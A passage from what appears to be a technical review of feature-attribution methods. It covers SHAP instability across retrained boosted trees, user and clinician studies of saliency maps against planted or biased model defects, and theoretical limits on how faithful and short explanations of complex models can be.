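At $\rho = 0.9$, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues, which compared how often the trees split on each feature, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect, and Caraker and colleagues call it an order-of-magnitude prediction.

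They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The proofs comprise 305 theorems and 16 axioms. The central theorem uses none of the axioms and assumes only that two models can disagree. The formula for the ratio does need axioms about how boosted trees split, and the simulation results contradict those axioms numerically. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that a real dataset meets them or that the formal statements mean what the text claims, and it doesn't check the experiments.

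### A survey of 77 datasets

To estimate how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, three or more of the 20 models ranked the two features in a different order from the majority.

| Number of features | Unstable datasets |
|---|---|
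| Under 20 | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| All | 52 of 77 (68%) |

The increase with the number of features is large, but some increase would occur even if individual pairs were equally stable in every dataset, because a single unstable pair makes the whole dataset count as unstable. If every correlated pair independently had a 5% chance of being unstable, a dataset with 10 such pairs would have a 40% chance of counting as unstable, and one with 50 pairs a 92% chance. A better comparison would report the share of unstable pairs in each dataset.

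Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch most pairs that lie right at the 10% threshold. But so small a sample also produces false positives. A pair that truly changes order in 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and among 20 independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one crosses it is 79%. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 68%. The models also used random subsets of the rows and columns. In a separate test with fixed data and no subsampling, boosted trees were deterministic, so every seed gave the same ranking.

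### Whether different models deserve different explanations

Disagreement between retrained models need not mean that the attribution method has failed. Different models compute different functions, so faithful attributions should differ between them. The theorem doesn't contradict this. Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model, and they distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a whole class of models learns. Ye and Farnia make a related distinction based on the user's purpose. A developer debugging one network needs scores that are sensitive to that network, but a scientist studying a disease needs scores that don't depend on the seed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had drawn the same distinction for changes to the input.

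The reply works for the developer, but a refused loan applicant is a harder case. In a simulation of 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 boosted-tree models and identified each model's main reason for refusing applicants. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason depended on the model. A bank would use only one of these models, and the reason drawn from it can accurately explain the decision. But if the bank retrains the model, the applicant may get a different reason for the same application. The bank could avoid giving a false impression by naming the correlated features as a group.

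### Averaging over models

Averaging scores across models makes them more stable but no longer faithful to any single model. Caraker and colleagues train $M$ models with different seeds and average each feature's absolute SHAP scores. In the copied-feature example, if half the models are $f = a$ and half are $f = b$, the Shapley values at (1, 1) average 1/4 for each feature. Each model's conditional Shapley values are also 1/4 for both features, so conditional removal gives the same tie here without retraining.

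The number of models needed depends on how different the features are. If the average gap between two scores is $\Delta$ and the gap varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $M$ models gives the wrong order about 5% of the time when

$$M = 2.71 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the gap is half its standard deviation, 11 models are enough, but if it is a tenth, 271 are needed. If the features are equally important, $\Delta$ is 0 and no number of models is enough, because adding models brings the averages closer together but which one is slightly higher is still random. The user then has to declare a tie, as Caraker and colleagues do when the average gap is less than 1.96 standard errors.

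Their evidence on real data is weaker than it looks. The order of the two measures of tumour size flipped in 44.8% of comparisons between single models, 45.2% between averages of 10 models and 29.8% between averages of 25. It never flipped with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so they had only one such average and could not compare it with another. Averaging also requires training $M$ models, which is practical for small tables but seldom for large networks.

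### Smoothing a single network

SmoothGrad is a cheaper alternative, because it averages over noisy copies of the input instead of over networks. Ye and Farnia prove limits on two kinds of error as the standard deviation $\sigma$ of this noise increases. Their stability error measures how much the map can change, on average over the randomness of training, when one training example changes. Their fidelity error is the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient. Under their assumptions about the network and its training,

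$$\text{stability limit} \propto \sigma^{-1/(1 + \beta c)}, \qquad \text{fidelity limit} \propto \sigma \sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of pixels, $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the training loss and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling the noise lowers the stability limit by 29% and doubles the fidelity limit.

Part of the gain in stability is trivial, because the smoothed gradient of a function with bounded output shrinks towards zero as the noise grows, and two nearly blank maps are close to each other whatever the networks have learned. Comparing only the highest-scoring pixels avoids this problem, because the ranking of pixels doesn't depend on the scale of the map. For the two networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet, smoothing increased the number of shared pixels from about 57 to about 109 of the top 500. The overlap also grew between networks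 of different designs. Even after smoothing, the two ResNet-50 maps differed in more than three quarters of their top pixels.

Fidelity error measures the distance from the exact slope, which predicted larger changes badly in the sine example. A larger fidelity error therefore doesn't always mean a worse description of the network. A user who cares about larger changes should test whether the smoothed scores predict them, and choose the amount of noise accordingly.

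## Studies with users and in medicine

Whether these failures matter in practice depends on how people use the scores. Researchers have mainly studied people who judge whether a network is fit for release and clinicians who make diagnoses with a network's help.

### Planted defects and quality testers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced four kinds of defect into image classification and checked whether attribution maps revealed them.

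| Defect | How they introduced it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | every bird on a sky, every dog in a bamboo forest | most maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | 10% of training labels flipped | similar maps whether a photograph's label was right or wrong |
| Lost weights | layers reset to random values from the top down | guided backpropagation and some kinds of LRP hardly reacted to the upper layers |
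| Unfamiliar inputs | pictures of clothing given to networks trained on other images | similar-looking maps, but mostly unrelated rankings of pixels |

Only the first result is encouraging. The network was 97% accurate on photographs of skies and bamboo forests without animals, so it had certainly learned to use the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that put all the importance on the background, and 13 of the 15 methods had a similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70. But Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on photographs of animals against such backgrounds can also recognise the animals alone, so the ideal map may not be correct.

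The result for wrong labels may not be due to a flaw in the maps. If one wrong label hardly changes what the network computes, the correct maps for the two networks are nearly the same.

The unfamiliar inputs show how inspecting maps by eye can mislead. On pictures of clothing, gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits had an average SSIM of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was about 0.001.

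Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for three of the networks were:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
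|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the networks with wrong labels, lost weights or unfamiliar breeds mainly because the predictions were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. A network that relies on the background can still name the right breed, so this is the defect testers most need attributions to detect. Most testers noticed that its maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the network anyway.

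Every tester saw maps, so the study can't show how much the maps helped beyond the predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues also note that many people can recognise dog breeds. Testers who couldn't tell whether a prediction was right might have relied more on the maps.

### Cues that nobody mentioned

Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow in the wolf experiment, but a developer usually doesn't know which spurious cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

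They also checked that the networks used the cue by adding it to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the network switched to the cue's class. They classified a network as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on empty backgrounds because it measures the cue's effect on the output.

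The next table gives the similarity between maps of tagged images and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A useful method should score high for networks that rely on the tag and low for networks that don't.

| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
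| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient highlighted the tag slightly better when the network *didn't* rely on it. As in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, a highlighted feature therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it. The methods also struggled to reveal the blurred background, even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it explicitly.

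A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at images without it. For untagged hand X-rays, the maps from the two kinds of network had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The maps differed, but maps from separately trained networks often differ anyway.

The 2022 study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues and others didn't. A control group saw only predictions. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user specifies, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The participants used the same scale from 1 to 5, and these are the medians:

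| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues apply a demanding standard, concluding that no method was effective without a warning because participants didn't clearly reject the spurious network. But participants who saw SmoothGrad maps rated it one point lower than the normal network, while the unwarned control group rated both the same. The maps apparently made people more cautious, though a median rating of 3 would probably not stop a release. Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious network.

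*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious cues. It evaluates a method by comparing its explanations for networks trained with and without such a cue. This can show that the explanations contain information about the cue, but not that a developer could find it in one network's explanations without a clean network for comparison.

### Clinicians with a biased model

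The largest randomized test of feature attribution in medicine, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in JAMA in 2023, gave clinicians deliberately biased predictions. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each viewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the participants, 226 saw the model's predictions with heatmaps drawn over the chest X-rays, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

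Some of the models were reasonably accurate, while others had a built-in bias, such as rating pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The table combines the baseline from Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) with the changes that Healthcare Dive reports.

| Help from the model | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
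| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 64.0% |

The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which wasn't statistically significant. The clinicians worked from written cases rather than with real patients. Such extreme biases may be rare, but they should also be easier to notice.

The heatmaps correctly showed where the models found their evidence. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap for the model that relied on age highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density falls with age. But it didn't show that the evidence was the patient's age. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia and then distrust the prediction. This is a shortcoming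 in the sense used earlier, and a more faithful map of the same kind wouldn't have removed it.

### When a map misses the disease

Researchers often judge a medical attribution by its overlap with the area that a radiologist marks as diseased. Low overlap can result from a fault in the model rather than the map. The biased model's heatmap, for example, would have scored badly against a radiologist's outline of the pneumonia. Low overlap can also occur when a network finds the disease correctly but the map highlights something else. High overlap doesn't prove that a map is faithful, since a map that always highlights the lungs will often include the diseased area whatever the network uses.

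In a 2024 study by Gulum and colleagues, 10 radiologists gave attribution maps for prostate scans poor ratings for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the maps located the lesions inaccurately. Here too, the ratings alone don't show whether the maps or the network was at fault.

One way to test whether a network used a lesion is to replace the lesion with healthy-looking tissue and run the network again. If the output for "cancer" falls sharply, the network was using the lesion, and the attribution map should have highlighted it. If the output hardly changes, the network may have been relying on something else, or the lesion may have been one of several signs that were each enough to produce that output. The replacement has to look realistic, or the network may react to the editing.

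### Trust and accuracy in other medical studies

Evidence from other trials is mostly weaker. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations; 37 of the studies used feature attribution. The median study had 10 participants, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Their total of 861 clinicians includes 118 participants from one study who weren't medical experts.

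Of the 33 studies that measured trust explicitly, 24 found that explanations increased it, and 23 of 34 studies of diagnostic decisions found an improvement. These counts include every type of explanation, and the second overstates their benefit. One improvement the review cites comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without help to 87.7% when they were then shown a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when a SmoothGrad map was added. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the increase from adding the map wasn't statistically significant. Of the decisions that doctors changed because of the maps, 31% were wrong.

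In a 2025 study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest one, and found them harder to understand.

Results from clinics are mixed. When 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, they didn't change their diagnoses. A 2025 study of narrowed neck arteries found a significant improvement across three centres. Neither study isolates the effect of the maps. The emergency physicians ignored both the predictions and the maps, and the improvement in the second study could have come from the predictions.

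Errors in attribution methods don't explain all of the over-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps didn't reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, even when accompanied by numerical information. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so an algorithm's mistakes can't account for the result. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the model's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

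Explanations can improve diagnoses, though. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added. The difference was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. As the title indicates, the explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's, so a plain heatmap might not have had the same effect.

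Another promising alternative is to show people a counterfactual, an altered version of the image that would have changed the network's answer. In the study with 118 non-experts, participants who saw counterfactual X-rays reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction than those who saw LIME or LRP maps. These ratings don't show whether counterfactuals would help people reject a wrong prediction, which is the more important test given the results of the trial with biased models.

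### Defects that attributions exposed

Attributions have still helped people find real defects. For example, they helped show that Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on irrelevant words, and tests on web pages confirmed this.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. A developer can check for this differently, by erasing the watermark from horse photographs, pasting it onto pictures of other things, and counting how many of the classifier's labels change. Adebayo and colleagues used the pasting step to establish which of their networks relied on a planted cue.

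Another check for medical images is to test the network on data from another hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2020 that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned shortcuts. If a shortcut comes from one hospital's equipment or labelling habits, accuracy should fall on X-rays from a hospital where these differ. A fall doesn't identify the shortcut, since the patients may differ too, but an attribution can suggest which marks to remove or swap next.

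Some shortcuts don't correspond to a particular region that an attribution map could highlight. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image. A developer could find this shortcut more easily without attribution, by checking whether the network still separates fractured from healthy hips when all the images come from the same scanner.

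## Theoretical reasons to expect more error in more complex models

The networks in these studies mostly sort images into a few categories. Newer models do much more, and a common argument predicts that attributions will describe them less well:

1. More capable models compute more complex functions.
2. An attribution has one number per feature, however complex the function is.
3. Therefore, the more capable the model, the more an attribution leaves out.

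In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argued that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere.

A model can be called complex because it has many features, interactions among many features at once, many layers, a sharply curved output, many parameters or a long description. These properties don't always increase together, and they affect attributions differently. For example, curvature makes gradients unstable but doesn't necessarily affect Shapley values.

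Counting outputs gives the argument some support. A function of $d$ binary inputs has one output for each of the $2^d$ input combinations. With ten inputs, it has 1,024 outputs, while its attribution has only ten scores. With 20 inputs, it has over a million outputs. But a larger network with the same ten inputs still has only 1,024 outputs, and if the function is linear, 11 numbers determine all of them, regardless of the network's size. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't establish a trend either, since it already applies to piecewise-linear functions of a single input.

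### Interactions among many features

The product $f = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$ extends AND to $d$ inputs. Suppose every input is 1 and the baseline is all zeros. If the inputs are switched from 0 to 1 one at a time, only the last switch changes the output. Each input is last in $1/d$ of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is $1/d$. But setting any single input back to 0 lowers the output by 1. Reading the Shapley value as the effect of deleting an input therefore understates that effect by $1 - 1/d$, which is 0.5 for two inputs and 0.9 for ten. Other complete methods have the same problem, because their scores must also sum to 1 and so average $1/d$.

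The value $1/d$ is correct as a share of the credit. It is wrong only as a prediction of the effect of deleting an input, and that error grows with the number of inputs that must act together (the order of the interaction).

Adding features without raising the order of their interactions doesn't widen the gap between a feature's Shapley value and the effect of deleting it. Suppose a model groups 1,000 features into 500 pairs, multiplies the two features in each pair, and outputs the average of the products. When every feature is 1, each Shapley value is 1/1,000, and deleting one feature lowers the output by 1/500. The Shapley value is half the effect of deletion, just as it is for a single pair. If the model instead multiplies its features in groups of ten, the Shapley value is a tenth of the effect.

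A higher order can also make the same score more accurate. OR of $d$ inputs is an interaction of order $d$, and its Shapley values at (1, ..., 1) are also $1/d$. Deleting one input doesn't change the output, so using the score to predict the effect of deletion gives an error of only $1/d$, which falls from 0.5 for two inputs to 0.1 for ten. The error grows with $d$ when the score is used to predict the effect of adding one input to the baseline, because the true effect is 1 and the score is still $1/d$.

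### Total and average error

Shapley values might simply be a poor choice for predicting deletions. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, therefore ask how well the best possible list of scores can do. They study self-attributing neural networks, which compute their output as a sum of contributions from features or groups of features. Their calculation applies to any list of scores $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_d$. If a user sets the features in $S$ to zero, the deletion error is

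$$\Big| f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Big|$$

The total error is the sum of this error over all $2^d$ possible sets. Finding the scores that minimise this total is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

For the product of $d$ inputs, You and colleagues prove that any list of scores has a total error at least as large as a bound given by the linear program. The theorem doesn't establish how fast this bound grows, but they computed it for 2 to 20 inputs and found that $-1.030 + e^{-1.171 + 0.665d}$ fits the results closely. This curve almost doubles with each added input. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues.

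The errors arise because these functions multiply their inputs. The paper describes the features as correlated, but the theorem involves no distribution of data.

For the product, we can confirm by hand that the error grows. Reordering the inputs doesn't change the function, so giving every input the same score can achieve the lowest total error. When $d$ is even, a score of $2/d$ for each input does this, and the total is $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$. The average in the last column of the table is this total divided by the number of sets.

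| Inputs | Error of the Shapley value for one deleted input | Number of sets | Lowest possible total error | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1,024 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1,048,576 | 184,755 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.08 |

The total error grows exponentially mainly because the number of sets does. The average error eventually falls, roughly as $0.8/\sqrt{d}$. A random set contains about half the inputs, and their scores of $2/d$ each add up to about 1, which is the true drop in the output. So a user who deletes features at random sees smaller errors on average as $d$ increases, provided the scores suit random deletion. Shapley values are unsuitable because their average error stays close to 0.5.

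With ten inputs, scores of $2/d$ predict that the output will drop by 0.2 when one input is deleted and by 2 when all ten are, but the true drop is 1 in both cases. They also violate completeness, because they add up to 2 when the output is 1.

You et al. also calculate the error for inserting features into an input of zeros. For the product, attributing zero to every feature gives a total insertion error of only 1, because the output stays at 0 until every input is present. For the sum of two overlapping products, they again fit an exponential curve to the computed bounds, though the fit is less close, and conjecture that the growth continues.

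The average error can also be tiny here. Suppose the model has 18 inputs and two products, with 12 inputs in each product and six shared. Attributing zero to every input gives a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 sets, an average of 0.0005, yet the user learns nothing about the model from the zeros. Neither a large total error nor a small average error shows how useful an attribution is.

### Scores for groups of features

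Scoring groups of inputs instead of individual inputs removes the error. The predicted effect of a deletion is then the sum of the scores of all groups that lose at least one member. The product needs only one group, which contains every input and has a score of 1. The predicted drop from deleting one or more inputs is therefore 1, which is correct. You et al. prove that $m$ groups suffice for any polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different sets of features.

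Unlike Shapley values, groups also distinguish AND from OR. At (1, 1), AND has one group, {a, b}, with a score of 1. OR equals $a + b - ab$, so {a} and {b} each score 1 and {a, b} scores −1. Deleting $a$ from OR removes {a} and {a, b}, whose scores cancel, so the predicted change is 0, which is correct.

The number of groups depends on the function. The product of ten inputs needs one group, but the OR of ten inputs needs 1,023, one for every nonempty subset of the inputs. A user couldn't read that many scores, though "any one of the ten inputs is enough" describes the function completely. The shortest explanation may therefore not be a list of scores.

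You et al. built a system that learns which groups of features to use. It selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the features, runs a trained network on each group separately, and adds up the weighted outputs. They report that it outperforms earlier self-attributing networks on image and text tasks. The group scores are exact for this new model, but they don't explain how the original network processes the features within a group. The new model's predictions can also differ from the original's.

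### Depth and shattered gradients

A deeper network can have many more linear regions, and therefore more borders where its gradient jumps. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how much of the similarity between gradients remains as layers are added. They wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, but gradient attributions use the same gradients.

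They considered ReLU networks with random starting weights and two typical inputs, for which half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. This holds on average in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. In each layer, half of the units that are active for one input are also active for the other, so the share of common paths halves. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

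$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^L$$

This is about 0.001 after ten layers. After 100 layers it is practically zero, and the gradients look like unrelated noise.

Skip connections slow this decay, because the skip path around a layer is active for both inputs. If the skip path and the layer contribute equally, the two inputs share all of the skip path's contribution and half of the layer's, so the correlation is multiplied by 3/4 at each layer instead of 1/2. It still falls to about 0.06 after ten layers.

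Skip connections help much more when combined with batch normalisation. The signal on the skip path accumulates contributions from all earlier layers, while batch normalisation keeps each new contribution at a constant size. Layer $l$ therefore supplies about $1/l$ of the total variance and lowers the correlation between gradients by a factor of about $1 - 1/(2l)$. Multiplying these factors gives a correlation of roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$, or 0.1 after 100 layers. Shrinking each layer's contribution to a tenth, as some designs do, raises this to 0.7. The correlation in an ordinary network falls to 0.5 after one layer, so a very deep network with these features can have more consistent gradients than a shallow one without them.

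Balduzzi and colleagues checked these predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs with untrained convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers. At 50 layers, the correlations between gradients no longer had visible structure in the network without skip connections, but still did in the network with them.

The analysis of gradient shattering has two limits that matter for attribution. It applies only to random starting weights, and the researchers expect shattering to decrease during training. Its typical inputs are also quite different from each other, and two unrelated photographs needn't have the same attribution map. The result would be more worrying if it applied to nearly identical photographs, but these activate mostly the same units.

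Balduzzi and colleagues also designed a way to initialize networks with no shattering at any depth. It pairs units so that one passes on the positive part of a signal and the other passes on the negative part, and mirrored weights recombine the two. Even a very deep network then starts as a linear function with the same gradient at every input, so depth makes complicated functions possible but doesn't guarantee them.

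### Computing exact answers

More complex models could also get worse attributions because exact attributions take too long to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that the difficulty of computing exact SHAP values has little to do with the size of the model.

If the features are independent, computing all the SHAP scores is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction of the proof follows from completeness, since subtracting the sum of the scores from $f(x)$ gives the average. In the other direction, a program can recover the scores by computing the average under several altered sets of feature probabilities and solving a system of linear equations.

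| Model, with independent features | Exact SHAP scores |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | fast |
| Decision tree | fast |
| Random forest or boosted trees | fast |
| Logistic regression | #P-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | #P-hard |

"Fast" means that the computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to certain logical puzzles, and most computer scientists expect that no fast general method exists for such problems. The computation is therefore fast for a forest with thousands of trees but #P-hard for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The proof for logistic regression uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two halves with equal sums.

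This hardness depends on weights with many digits. Suppose a logistic regression has 100 binary features and weights between −10 and 10, rounded to the nearest thousandth. Its weighted sum then has at most about a million possible values, so a computer can quickly calculate the probability of each one and use those probabilities to calculate the average output.

If the features aren't independent, SHAP scores can be hard to compute even for the simplest model. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that reads one column and outputs its value. They show that computing its conditional SHAP scores is #P-hard when the missing features follow the empirical distribution of a dataset. The difficulty comes entirely from the data. The same result rules out a fast exact algorithm for decision trees under this distribution, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

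*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) covers several other questions that do become harder for neural networks. One is how few features must change to change the model's decision. For a linear classifier with binary inputs, a program can change the features in order of their effect on the decision. For a neural network, the problem is NP-complete, because a network can represent any logical formula, and finding an input that changes the network's decision can be as hard as finding one that satisfies the formula.

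Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for its models. By this definition, and under standard assumptions, linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks, and one of their results suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. These results are the clearest theoretical support for the common argument, but they concern the worst case. Some networks of a given size are easy to analyse, and the theorems don't establish how often training produces one that is hard to analyse.

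Problems that are hard to solve exactly can also have good approximate solutions. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) also shows when approximation is hard, but those results concern error relative to the size of the score. Absolute error is easier to control. If the features are independent and the model's output lies between 0 and 1, averaging over 10,000 random feature orders gives each Shapley value a standard error of at most 0.01, whatever the model.

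An error of 0.01 is small enough for ten features but not for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Completeness keeps the photograph's average score below 0.00002, so the error could be larger than most of the scores. With a fixed number of model runs, sampling error becomes a bigger problem as the number of features rises, even if the model is no more complicated.

### How long a complete explanation must be

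Rudin's claim has a simple formal counterpart in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), which treats an explanation as a second function that approximates the model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. If the explanation has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model, its output must differ from the model's on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model's complexity could be no higher than the explanation's.

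The theorem doesn't limit how rare the differences can be. Suppose a network follows a short rule for black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, except for 1,000 patternless images whose labels it has memorised. Describing these exceptions could take hundreds of thousands of bits, but the short rule matches the network on all the other possible images, of which there are about $10^{236}$. An explanation that omits the exceptions is incomplete, but few users would ever encounter one of them.

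Rao also argues that explanations must become exponentially longer as the number of features grows. He considers a model whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Dividing the input space into a grid and recording one output per cell gives an explanation with limited error. If $L$ is 1, each input lies between 0 and 1, and the error may be at most 0.1, this method uses 64 cells for two features and about a trillion for ten.

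These figures are upper limits on the length needed, and many functions, including linear ones, have much shorter explanations. Rao also gives a lower limit for every model of this kind, but it can't be correct as stated, because a constant function satisfies the condition and a very short program describes it exactly, whatever the number of features.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the model's performance. They consider a model that gives each possible output $y$ a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ for the input $x$. An explanation $e$ is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate these probabilities from it to any desired precision. If $\ell$ is the length of $e$ in bits, then

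$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \ge C(y \mid x) + c$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The first term measures performance, and it is small when the model gives the correct output a high probability.

The proof relies on data compression. Someone with the explanation can calculate the probabilities and use them to encode $y$ in about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits, with short codes for likely outputs. The explanation and the code together describe $y$, so they can't be much shorter than its shortest description given $x$. For example, if $C(y \mid x)$ is 10,000 bits and the code takes 4,000, the explanation for that single input must be at least roughly 6,000 bits, or about 860 characters of plain English text, ignoring the constant and the logarithm.

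Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model can't perform well in a complex environment and also have a short, completely faithful explanation. But their inequality also counts a random environment as complex. The results of 1,000 fair coin tosses, for example, usually have no description much shorter than 1,000 bits. The best possible model gives every sequence the same probability, and that statement is a short, completely faithful explanation of the model. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the performance term is also 1,000 bits, which counts as poor performance.

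The inequality also hardly restricts explanations of image classifiers. Ten bits can name any one of 1,000 labels, so $C(y \mid x)$ is at most about ten bits plus a constant, and a very short explanation can satisfy the inequality. The restriction is stronger for models that produce long texts or images. Even then, a list of the possible outputs with their probabilities can be a completely faithful explanation in this sense, although it doesn't tell the user which input features mattered. Suzuki and Wang point out that adding a network's internal values to the output can extend the result to its internal workings.

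A network's code and weights together are a completely faithful explanation by this definition, but nobody could read them. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a network with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading without a break takes in about 4 billion bits of text a year, so reading this network would take 14 years.

Suzuki and Wang still recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, or else accepting a simpler model that performs less well. An attribution is already a partial explanation, and neither their inequality nor Rao's theorem shows that it is a bad partial explanation. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work. Without such limits, this theory does not establish that the errors of partial explanations grow as models become more complex.

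### Large networks that compute simple functions

A network's parameter count limits how complicated its function can be, but the function may be much simpler than that limit allows. Balduzzi and colleagues' network with mirrored weights, for instance, computes a linear function before training, even with 200 layers. For that function, gradient times input gives each feature's exact contribution.

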